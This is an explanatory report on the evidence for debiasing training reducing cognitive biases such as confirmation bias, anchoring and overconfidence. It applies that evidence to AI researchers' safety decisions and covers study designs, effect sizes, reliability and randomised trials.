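# Does training in debiasing and reflective practice reduce cognitive bias in AI researchers' safety decisions?

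## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce systematic error in people's judgements. Psychologists have worked on it since at least 1982, when Baruch Fischhoff reviewed existing methods for reducing hindsight bias and overconfidence. Medical schools, intelligence agencies and teachers of critical thinking have since taken it up. Whether it would help AI researchers with safety decisions is an open question. A safety decision is a judgement by technical staff about what to test, how to read a result, or whether a model or experiment is safe enough to go ahead. There appear to be no controlled trials with AI researchers, so the evidence comes from other people, mostly students.

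### An invented example

A researcher at an AI company expects a new model to pass a safety evaluation, which measures how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. Early runs suggested a rate of about 1%. The full evaluation has five equal-sized sets of requests. The model helped with 2% of the requests in each of four sets and 12% in the fifth. Her team has spent six months on the model's safeguards. She must now either run further tests or approve the release.

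Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. She would show it by combing the fifth set for badly worded requests while leaving the other four unchecked. Anchoring means letting a first number or idea pull later estimates towards it. The five sets average 4%, but with the early 1% in mind she writes "about 2%" in her summary. The sunk cost fallacy means continuing something because of what one has already put into it. The six months of work cannot be recovered whether or not the model ships, but they feel like a reason to ship it. Overconfidence means overestimating one's own ability. She may trust her reading of thirty transcripts to settle what the fifth set left open. These definitions are close to those in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a systematic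 review of whether debiasing lasts and carries over to new situations.

She could also be right to approve, since the fifth set may be full of faulty requests. Approval alone doesn't show bias, and a colleague who expected the model to fail could make the same mistakes in the other direction.

### Bias and the standard it departs from

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or known fact. The question concerns bias in people, not the skewed outputs of AI models that are often also called bias. The word "systematic" separates bias from plain error. Someone who guesses too high as often as too low may be badly wrong each time and still have no bias. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in his book *Bias* (discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), gives the example of a biased coin, which departs systematically from the even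 split that a fair coin would give. A single release decision cannot reveal a researcher's bias, just as a single toss cannot reveal a coin's. Detecting it would take many decisions by the same researcher, or many people facing the same decision.

The standard for judging bias needs stating because writers define it differently. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), writing for doctors in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, borrow the phrase "predictable deviations from rationality". Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, speak of deviations from normative forms of processing, meaning the way one ought to reason. Their version suits release decisions rather well, since nobody may learn for months, or ever, whether a given release was safe. If the researcher would have accepted the fifth set without question had it come out at 2%, she is holding one kind of evidence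 to two standards of proof, and a colleague can point that out without knowing how the model will behave. Waiting to judge her decision by its result would be what psychologists call outcome bias, which can make a reckless release look sound because nothing went wrong.

Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, use "bias" more loosely, to mean any disposition to reach a particular kind of conclusion, whether helpful or harmful, and they would correct only the ones that cause trouble. A safety team that treats every doubtful result as a failure has a bias in this sense. Whether it has one in the stricter sense depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is far worse than a delay, the standard may require a low threshold for further testing. Croskerry and colleagues similarly allow doctors to rule out the worst case first,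 which can waste resources but misses fewer of the diagnoses that matter. So training that made people more cautious, or less cautious, would not automatically have made them less biased.

### Training, reflection and mindfulness

Much debiasing doesn't involve training. *An indirect debiasing method* recounts that Fischhoff sorted the methods by whether the fault lies in the person, the task, or a mismatch between the two. In the example, the company could leave the researcher as she is and give the results to a second team that never saw the early runs. Korteling and colleagues suspect that such changes to the setting are more promising than attempts to improve people's thinking. They may be right, but this report is about training people.

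Debiasing training is teaching meant to make people commit a bias less often in later judgements. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a very short version that Isler and colleagues built for online experiments. Participants answer three questions that each demonstrate a different bias, such as ignoring how common something is. They then see the correct answers with explanations, write down what they have learned in their own words, and are told to rely on reflection in the next task. Scores on a brief reasoning test improved. Longer versions use lectures, videos or computer games.

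Structured reflection is a fixed set of questions or steps by which a person re-examines a judgement before acting on it. For example, the researcher might have to write down, before she signs, what she would conclude if the fifth set were the sound one and the other four were too easy. Structured reflection can succeed by improving the judgement at hand even if it has no effect a month later, whereas training has to improve later judgements. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) makes much the same distinction in medicine, between educational strategies that prepare a doctor for future cases and workplace strategies that a doctor uses on the current case.

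Reflective practice is the habit of examining one's own professional judgements, during or after the work, to improve them. For example, a researcher might keep a log of her release decisions and the reasons for them, and review it every few months. Reflective practice is hard to study because it has no fixed form, so two people who both say they reflect on their work may be doing quite different things.

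Mindfulness practice consists of exercises that train attention to present experience without reacting to it, such as following one's breath and letting thoughts pass. These exercises don't deal with evidence or probability, so if they improve judgement they must do so indirectly, perhaps because the researcher notices that those six months of work are swaying her and lets the feeling pass before she decides. Croskerry and colleagues list mindfulness and reflection together, as ways of stepping back from a first impression in order to check it. But evidence about reflection isn't evidence about mindfulness, because a doctor who reflects on a diagnosis goes back to the patient's symptoms, which a doctor attending to her breathing may not do.

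### From knowing about a bias to a better outcome

Suppose the researcher has taken a course on cognitive bias. A good deal still has to go right before anyone is safer for it.

| Step | In the example | What a study could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the bias | She can explain confirmation bias | Answers to a quiz on definitions |
| Noticing the situation | She sees that she is checking only the fifth set | Whether people spot the moment at which a bias could act |
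| Correcting the judgement | Her estimate moves from 2% to about 4% | Answers to problems that have a known standard |
| Deciding differently | She orders further tests | Choices at work, or in a realistic task with no reminder of the course |
| Getting a better outcome | The tests expose a fault, and the team repairs it before release | Fewer failures or less harm afterwards |

Psychologists have long studied the early part of this sequence. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke proposed in 1994 that to undo a bias, a person must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. Kenyon and Beaulac apply this to the classroom. They observe that many courses teach the names and definitions of biases on the assumption that students will later recall them, notice when they apply, and act accordingly. They think this assumption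 is mostly false.

One reason is the bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than other people. A researcher can know that people generally favour their own hypotheses and still be sure that she is not doing so now. Introspection is a poor check. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of a law partner who interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant, argues against hiring him, and then wonders whether the attorney's race influenced her. She cannot tell, because she doesn't know how her impression formed. The AI researcher likewise cannot tell whether bias influenced her low opinion of the fifth set.

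Noticing a bias does not guarantee a good correction either. If the researcher suspects that she is leaning towards release but does not know how far, she may adjust too little, or so much that she errs the other way. Kenyon and Beaulac cite experiments in which people who tried to talk themselves out of a bias ended up more biased, and they warn that a person who believes she has checked her view for distortion may hold it more firmly than before. Spelling out alternative outcomes and what would have had to happen to bring them about works fairly well in experiments, but people seldom do this unprompted, and experimenters usually guide them.

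Correcting a researcher's judgement may not change the decision, because other people and deadlines also affect it. The researcher may conclude that the model needs more testing and lose the argument in a meeting. A group can also decide well without any improvement in a member's judgement. Kenyon and Beaulac describe a hiring committee on which one member wrongly rates the best candidate as inferior, but the majority votes to hire her anyway. A company's releases may therefore go well because of its procedures, even if its staff are as biased as ever. Equally, excellent training may not change a company's releases. Luck also makes outcomes an unreliable measure of decisions, since further tests on a safe model will find nothing even if ordering them was wise.

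A study can test one of these steps properly without testing the others, and the medical literature has several examples. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) presents a lecture for first-year hospital doctors. Most of its stated aims are to define, identify, recognise and discuss, which belong to knowing and noticing. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports on training in "cognitive forcing strategies", rules for when a doctor should stop and reason analytically. Emergency doctors in training who went through simulated traps and then a lesson said they knew more about such strategies. In a separate study by Sherbino, training of this kind did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors on computer-based cases. These results are compatible because the first concerns self-reported knowledge and the second concerns accuracy. The same review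 also describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals with debiasing training made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The trial used written vignettes, so it shows that the professionals' judgements improved on paper but not what they did with their own patients.

Whether people decide differently after training is the hardest step to observe, and some researchers have asked participants directly. Aczel, Bago, Szollosi and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, taught some people about biases through definitions and coping strategies, and others through analogies between situations where the same bias arises. Four weeks later they asked whether participants remembered having decided anything differently because of the training. For a group of statistical biases, 58% of those taught through analogies said yes,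 compared with 32% of those taught through definitions and coping strategies. Korteling and colleagues do not count this as a measure of changed behaviour, which is reasonable because people who enjoyed a course and believe in it may recall effects it never had.

### Randomised trials and control groups

Even for a single step, a study has to show that the training caused the change. Testing people before and after a course isn't enough, because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the course. People get better at a test by taking it. A company may pick staff for training because they did badly, and people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, even without help. A well-publicised accident in the same month might also make everyone more careful.

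Taking the test has a measurable effect of its own. In a study reviewed by Korteling and colleagues, Rhodes and colleagues showed one group a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, the group was less biased on the test than it had been straight after watching. It improved less than people who had played debiasing games, but a before-and-after study of the video alone would have appeared to show that the video reduced bias.

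A control group helps separate the effect of the training from other causes of improvement. It consists of comparable people who do not get the training, or get a different one, and who take the same tests at the same times. Suppose the trained group goes from 50 to 62 points on a test of sound judgement, and the control group goes from 50 to 58. The trained group gained 12 points, but the control group gained 8 without the training, so the estimated effect of the training is 4 points.

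The groups must be alike to begin with, however, and people who choose a course differ from people who do not. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cites a finding that social science students improved more in statistical reasoning over their degree than students of the humanities or natural sciences. Their courses may well be the reason, but the students chose their subjects, and those who chose social science might have been readier to pick up statistics. A randomised trial removes this doubt by using a coin toss or a computer to assign each person to the training or to the control group. The assignment doesn't depend on how able or keen anyone is, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, which matters less the more people take part.

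Random assignment does not widen what a study measures, so even a flawless trial that ends with a quiz measures only quiz answers. What the control group did also matters. In most of the game studies that Korteling and colleagues review, the control group watched a video about the same biases. If the game and the video produce equal results, both may have worked or neither may have, and telling which requires another group that was taught nothing about bias.

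## How cognitive bias and its reduction are measured

Most debiasing studies measure bias with short written problems. Many are decades old, and researchers reword them for students, online workers or professionals. When researchers report that training reduced confirmation bias, they usually mean that people gave fewer wrong answers to problems like the ones below.

### Testing a rule and finding a cause

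In the four-card task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule holds for the four cards: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The right answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K doesn't matter because the rule applies only to vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, because either a vowel or a consonant behind it would fit the rule. Many people choose A and 4, the vowel and the even number mentioned in the rule, and leave out the 7, which could prove the rule false.

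Another common problem is to find a cause. Tschirgi (1980), in *Sensible Reasoning*, gave adults and schoolchildren eight everyday stories in which several things together produce a good or bad result. In one, someone bakes a cake with honey and a particular flour and fat. The cake comes out well, and he thinks the honey is the reason. To test this, he should bake again with the same flour and fat but a different sweetener. If he keeps the honey and changes the other two, he still won't know how the cake turns out without honey.

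Tschirgi suggested that people learn to test ideas in situations where they want to repeat a good result or get rid of a bad one. Someone who mainly wants another good cake has good reason to keep the honey, so the "wrong" answer can be sensible for that purpose. An AI team could face the same conflict if it changed the training data, the instructions and the output filter in one week, and harmful answers fell. To check whether the filter was responsible, the team should test the model with only the filter removed, but few people will want to do that once the model is behaving well.

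In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) modelled their questions on these two kinds of problem and wrote extra versions about national risks such as floods and terrorism. Each person's score was the fraction of their answers that showed confirmation bias, so a score of 0.4 means that four answers in ten were biased.

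### When testing positive cases makes sense

Wason had published a different task in 1960, and psychologists still disagree about what it shows. The experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and tells participants that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants propose other sets, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. Most people soon suspect something like "numbers that go up by two" and try 6, 8, 10 and similar sets. Every set fits, so they grow confident. But the rule is "increasing numbers". No set that goes up by two could have revealed this, because all such sets increase. Participants needed to try a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

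Wason thought that people were seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead call this a positive test strategy, in which people test cases where they expect to find the property in question. They argue that this strategy is often good, and that whether it misleads depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

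If the participant still guesses "up by two" but the real rule is "consecutive even numbers", testing 1, 3, 5 proves the guess wrong, because the set fits the guess but gets a no. Sets that don't go up by two would never expose the mistake, because they break the real rule as well. If the real rule is "three even numbers", either kind of test can expose the mistake, since 1, 3, 5 gets an unexpected no and 4, 6, 2 gets an unexpected yes. Wason deliberately chose a rule for which positive tests would fail. Outside the laboratory, people don't know in advance which of these situations they are in.

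*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also points out that people can solve the task without trying to disprove their guess. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who kept Wason's rule but labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail, yet they did much better. They treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it, which led them to the sets they would otherwise have ignored.

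The same reasoning applies to the AI researcher in the earlier example, who hopes that bad wording explains the 12% rate in her fifth set of requests. She can reasonably start with the badly worded requests. If the model refused nearly all of them, her explanation fails. If it helped with many of them, it would be a mistake to stop there, because the model may have helped with the well-worded ones just as often.

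So a person who turns over A and 4 has given a logically wrong answer in the four-card task, but the habit behind it may not serve them badly at work. Training may teach people to spot puzzles in which positive tests fail without making them any better at choosing tests when they don't know the rule. They might even get worse if they came to distrust positive tests everywhere.

### Anchoring and the bias blind spot

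Researchers usually test for anchoring by showing people a number and then asking them for an estimate. In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given similar estimates, whatever the true figure was. The 20-point gap between their medians is the measure of anchoring.

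Bias is harder to identify in one person, because someone who saw 65 and answered 45 might have answered 45 anyway. Relevant anchors make this harder still, because they should have some influence on the answer. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) used both relevant and irrelevant anchors, as well as some questions in which people come up with the starting number themselves.

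The researcher's early result of 1% is a relevant anchor because it is evidence about the model, and she could reasonably combine it with the 4% from the full evaluation. But an average weighted by number of requests would be 2% only if the early runs contained twice as many requests as the full evaluation. Early runs are usually much smaller, and if hers were, her estimate of "about 2%" gives them too much weight.

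The bias blind spot needs a different kind of test, because it concerns what people believe about themselves. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a 14-item scale in *Bias Blind Spot*. Each item describes a bias, such as reacting to contrary evidence by holding a belief more strongly. Participants rate how much they show the bias, and how much the average American does, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The score is the rating for the average American minus the rating for oneself, averaged over the items. It ranges from −6 to 6, and a positive score means people think they are less biased than the average American. On the item about contrary evidence, participants rated the average American 5.55 and themselves 3.98.

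No single person's score can be marked wrong, since some people really are less biased than average. The evidence for a blind spot is that so many people claim to be less biased than average. Scopelliti and colleagues found that 85% of 661 participants did so, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were right. Among 100 participants, scores correlated at only 0.02 to 0.14 with tests of decision-making skills such as applying decision rules and judging risks consistently. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no correlation between the blind spot and confirmation bias, before or after training.

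A lower blind spot score after a course is therefore poor evidence of better judgement. A course may also lower the score easily, because a lesson on how everyone underestimates their own bias nearly tells participants what to answer. The scale is more useful for predicting who will respond to advice and training. People with high scores tended to ignore advice, and they responded less to training against a different bias.

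### Knowing about a bias and committing it

Someone can pass a test of knowledge about a bias and fail a test of whether they commit it, or the reverse. In a knowledge test, people might get a description of an analyst who reads only the reports that support her view, and then have to name the bias. In a test of whether they commit the bias, people do the four-card selection task, with no mention of bias.

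Morewedge and colleagues gave people both kinds of test before and after either a video or a computer game about the same three biases. Both groups scored about 35 out of 100 on knowledge before the training. Immediately afterwards, the video group scored 69 and the game group scored 59. The video would have seemed more effective if the researchers had tested only knowledge, but the game group committed less bias.

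### Effect sizes

A gain of six points means little unless one knows how much people's scores usually differ. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in units of that spread:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average, and researchers usually pool it across the two groups. If trained people average 62, untrained people average 56 and the standard deviation is 12, then d is the difference of 6 divided by 12, or 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 69% of the untrained group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Where a high score means more bias, a successful course gives a negative difference, and many authors drop the minus sign.

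Cohen's d tends to come out slightly too large in small samples. Hedges' g corrects for this:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

N is the total number of people in the two groups. With ten people in each group, a d of 0.5 becomes a g of about 0.48, but with a hundred in each, the correction hardly changes the value.

The choice of standard deviation can matter much more. In a before-and-after study, some researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's scores, and others by the standard deviation of their gains. If scores on the two occasions correlate at 0.8, the same gain gives a d of 0.5 by the first method and about 0.79 by the second. Readers should therefore check how d was calculated before comparing a before-and-after study with a randomised trial.

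### Reliability

A bias test also has to measure the same thing from one item to the next. Researchers often check this with Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If scores on the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who do well on one item also tend to do well on the others, their totals spread out more and alpha rises towards 1.

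Longer tests usually have a higher alpha. The 14 items of the blind spot scale have an average correlation of only 0.30, but the scale's alpha is 0.86. Six items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.72. Scopelliti and colleagues take 0.70 as the minimum for an acceptable scale. In a pilot, both sets of national-risk questions written by Heerma van Voss and colleagues fell below this minimum, with an alpha of 0.67 for the seven cause-finding questions and 0.52 for the six rule-testing questions. The anchoring test of Morewedge and colleagues also had an alpha of 0.52 immediately after training.

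Low reliability makes a real effect look smaller. Each person's score is partly skill and partly luck, such as a misread question or a good guess. Luck averages out over a large group, so it doesn't change the expected difference between trained and untrained people. But it does spread out the individual scores, and d divides by that spread. If reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between people, then:

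observed d = true d × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.52, a true d of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √0.52, or about 0.36. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5 at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 64 people in each group. For a d of 0.36, they need about 122, more than many organisations could supply.

A course may therefore be useful even if it shows a weak result on an unreliable test. But the formula describes what happens on average, and a small study with a noisy test can also overestimate the effect by chance. A high alpha is little evidence that a test measures bias, since a quiz on definitions can have one too.

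### Three ways of comparing results

Suppose three groups take a test of sound judgement twice, a week apart. The test is scored from 0 to 100, higher scores are better, and the standard deviation is 12. Between the tests, one group takes a debiasing course and improves from 50 to 62. Another watches a debiasing video and improves from 50 to 60. The third gets no training but still improves from 50 to 56, because its members have seen similar problems before. Taking the test twice therefore accounts for half of the course group's 12-point gain.

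| Design | Gains compared | Apparent effect of the course | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Course: 12 points | 12 points | 1.0 |
| Training against another training | Course: 12 points; video: 10 points | 2 points | 0.17 |
| Training against no training | Course: 12 points; no training: 6 points | 6 points | 0.5 |

Testing only the course group would make the effect look twice as large as it is. Heerma van Voss and colleagues used a before-and-after design to compare risk analysts with students, but both groups had the same training, so the comparison cannot show how much people improve without it. Half of the participants took one version of the questions first and half took the other, which prevents a difference in difficulty between the versions from looking like an effect of training. Practice could still affect the results, because everyone had already answered similar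 questions by the time of the second test.

Comparing the course with the video understates the course's effect, because the video also reduces bias. The course beats the video by only 2 points. Morewedge and colleagues compared games with videos and had no untrained group, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement in both groups came from taking the test again.

Only the comparison with untrained people shows the 6 points that the course added. This comparison can still mislead if the untrained people lose interest and try less hard on the second test. Giving them an unrelated lesson of the same length would help prevent that.

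### Why self-report is not enough

Asking people whether a course had improved their judgement would be far cheaper but may be unreliable, because they would have to know how they would have decided without it. A trial with software developers shows how badly people can misjudge such a comparison, even in work they know well.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer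 when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about how AI affected the time taken. None of them did the same task both with and without AI. Similarly, nobody makes the same decision both with and without having taken a debiasing course.

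The developers also reported the task times themselves, so the trial still relied partly on self-report. But recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. The coin toss let the researchers compare conditions without such estimates, and they had screen recordings of much of the work.

The slowdown may well be out of date. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less among new recruits. The confidence intervals for the change in time ran from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so both included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI,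 and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say by how much.

Neither study tested debiasing training. The 2025 trial measured how accurately developers assessed their own speed, but its results are still a good reason not to accept people's own estimates of how much a course helped them.

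Knowing about the problem may change what people report. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI tools. METR's staff estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other subgroup did, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. They may have been right to be cautious, but the survey provided no way to check any subgroup's estimates.

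## Lessons, videos and games that teach about bias

Psychologists who teach people about bias mostly combine four methods that date back to Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982). A teacher can warn people that a bias may affect them, tell them which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback on their own answers, or coach them at length with feedback and ways of countering the bias. The methods differ greatly in the effort they require. For the AI researcher in the earlier example, a warning could be one sentence saying that people tend to find what they expect. A teacher could explain the direction of the bias by adding that she will probably underestimate the model's failure rate. Feedback would require a record of her past estimates and the results of further testing, and coaching would take hours of practice on results from many models.

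### Early failures

The first attempts were discouraging. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) describes eight experiments on people's confidence in their own judgements. Participants were almost always overconfident, even when the experimenters warned them that the tasks were hard.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants much more intensive training, with 11 sessions that each involved 200 probability estimates followed by detailed feedback. Participants learned a good deal, but nearly all of it from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

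A few procedures did reduce overconfidence, but Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, suspected that people had simply picked up hints about how to change their numbers. Suppose someone is 85% sure of her answers on average and gets 70% of them right. If she learns that people are overconfident, she can lower her stated confidence in every answer by 15 points. She will no longer test as overconfident, but she will be no better at telling which of her answers are wrong. The same doubt applies to any course whose students can work out how they are expected to respond on the test, and later studies differ in how well they address it.

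### A game about a missing neighbour

Interest in training revived in the early 2010s, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for a programme called Sirius. To explain the concern about bias, Morewedge and colleagues cite a 2005 report to the US president, which concluded that analysts had tended to discount evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Several teams independently built educational games for Sirius. *Iterative Design of Serious Games* (2021) describes the programme's two phases, each with three biases and three rounds of testing.

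In one of the games, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbour who has disappeared and clears her of a crime. In each of the three levels, the player must use limited evidence to make decisions such as how to test a hypothesis or interpret another character's behaviour. The designers chose situations that tend to bring out confirmation bias or the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their personality and neglecting their circumstances.

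Each level ends with a review in which experts define the biases and give examples. Players rate how biased they think they were and then find out how biased their choices actually were, which can reveal the bias blind spot. They then work through practice problems on confirmation bias, five over the whole game, and learn immediately whether each answer is right. The review also teaches general advice, such as considering other explanations, and some formal rules. One rule, which the baker with the honey cake needed, is to change only the suspected cause and keep everything else the same.

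The comparison was a 30-minute video, *Unbiasing Your Biases*, in which a narrator defines the same biases, actors commit them in short scenes, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid them. The video uses the first two of Fischhoff's methods and includes some coaching advice, but it gives viewers no feedback or practice. The game uses all four methods and takes about an hour. If players do better than viewers, the reason could be the feedback, the practice, the additional rules or the extra half-hour. Morewedge and colleagues favour feedback and practice as the explanation, but they say that only more research can settle the question.

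### What the game and the video achieved

Morewedge and colleagues recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh for a first experiment and 269 for a second. Most had been to college, and their average age was in the twenties. The researchers randomly assigned each person to play the game or watch the video. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 took an online follow-up test eight weeks later. In the second, 238 completed the session and 192 took the follow-up test twelve weeks later. The second experiment used a new game and video, which covered anchoring, projection (assuming others share one's own feelings, thoughts and values) and over-reliance on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case).

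The table shows how far each group's bias had fallen since the test before training, as Cohen's d.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, overall** | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
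| **Second experiment, overall** | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

By the usual rule of thumb, these are mostly medium or large effects, and many lasted for months after a single session. People tend to quote the overall figures, which make the training look slightly more effective than it is. In the first experiment, the game's overall d of 1.68 is higher than its d for any of the three biases. Averaging three tests partly cancels out lucky and unlucky answers, so people's scores lie closer together and the same gain produces a larger d. For confirmation bias alone, the game's d was 1.09 straight after training and 0.58 eight weeks later.

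In the first experiment, the game reduced bias more than the video. Players' overall bias scores fell by 46% immediately and were still 35% lower after eight weeks, compared with 19% and 20% for viewers. The gap was much smaller in the second experiment. The video worked about as well as the game against anchoring and, by the twelve-week test, against representativeness. The game remained clearly better only for projection. Feedback and practice may therefore matter more for some biases than for others, or the second video may have been better than the first.

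Viewers had learned more definitions than players by the end of the session, but the advantage didn't last. After eight weeks the video group scored 51 out of 100 on knowledge and the game group 48, and both had lost much of their gain. The video group lost more than half of its gain in knowledge, while its reduction in bias hardly changed. People may therefore keep a habit after forgetting the name of the bias it guards against. But because there was no untreated group, there is also an explanation less favorable to the training.

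Because there was no untreated group, every figure in the table includes any gain from taking similar tests three times. In *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017), an independent evaluation, people who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than immediately afterwards. If the same thing happened in Pittsburgh, the debiasing video's effect could have faded while practice with the tests made up for the loss, keeping the total near 20%. Practice doesn't account for everything, though, since the game players in that evaluation still improved more than the people who watched the unrelated video.

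The first experiment also included a small test of whether people improved on kinds of problem they hadn't been taught. The researchers used six kinds of confirmation bias problem, and the game taught three of them. The taught kinds included Tschirgi's cause-finding stories and Wason's three-number task, and the untaught kinds included the four-card task. Right after playing, people had improved about equally on the taught kinds (d = 0.78) and the untaught kinds (d = 0.79). Eight weeks later, d was 0.24 for the taught kinds and 0.65 for the untaught kinds.

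This is encouraging because players can't have memorised answers to problems that the game never showed them. It is odd that people seemed to retain more on the untaught problems than on the taught ones, but the later results for the two did not differ reliably once the researchers allowed for different starting scores. Practice with the tests might explain part of the result. All six kinds of problem were written, and participants knew the study was about their judgement. Sellier (2019) later measured confirmation bias through people's solutions to a case, without telling them that it was being measured.

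### Learning by comparing cases

People often fail to use a lesson because the new situation doesn't look like the old example. A student who learns about sunk costs from a story about a theatre ticket may not think of the lesson when her thesis isn't working. One remedy is to show people two stories that look different and let them discover what the stories have in common.

In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel and colleagues tested two ways of teaching about bias in a study of 154 Hungarian university students. They randomly assigned 100 students to two training groups of 50 and left 54 untrained. One training group learned about six biases by analogy and four through a presentation, and the other learned about the same biases with the methods swapped. The presentation gave an example of each bias, an explanation and ways to avoid it. The training by analogy used the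 same examples and advice, but students first compared stories in groups of two or three. They then recalled or imagined occasions when they might commit the bias, and discussed what they would do.

Four weeks later, training had made a detectable difference only on a combined score for four statistical biases, such as trusting a small sample as much as a large one. Students who had learned about these biases by analogy did better than untrained students. Those who had only seen the presentation scored between the two groups and did not differ reliably from either. Neither kind of training measurably improved results on anchoring, sunk costs, overconfidence, outcome bias or framing (being swayed by how a choice is worded).

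Even the one positive result is uncertain. The analogy training took about two hours and the presentation about one, so the extra time may have helped. Aczel and colleagues also tested six outcomes, so even if the training had no effect, there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one would reach statistical significance. The negative results are also uncertain. The questionnaire had one question per bias, with 30 to 60 seconds to answer it, and groups of about 50 are too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Nearly two-thirds of students answered the anchoring question correctly before any training, which left less room to improve.

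### Fifty-four randomised trials

Single studies of this size can easily mislead. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) collected 54 randomised trials in education, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 trials that allowed a comparison between the biases people committed after training and those in control conditions, the average effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

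That is a small effect. On a test with a standard deviation of 12 points, it is about 3 points, and the average trained student would score higher than about 60% of untrained students. A trial would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than four times as many as Aczel and colleagues had. The confidence interval is for the average effect across all the trials, so a particular course could have an effect well above 0.39 or below 0.14.

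Even the average of 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also rated all 54 trials as having an unclear or high "risk of bias", which here means flaws in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as letting participants with poor results drop out. An unclear rating may only mean that a report left out details, but without a single trial rated good, the evidence behind the average is weak, however many students took part.

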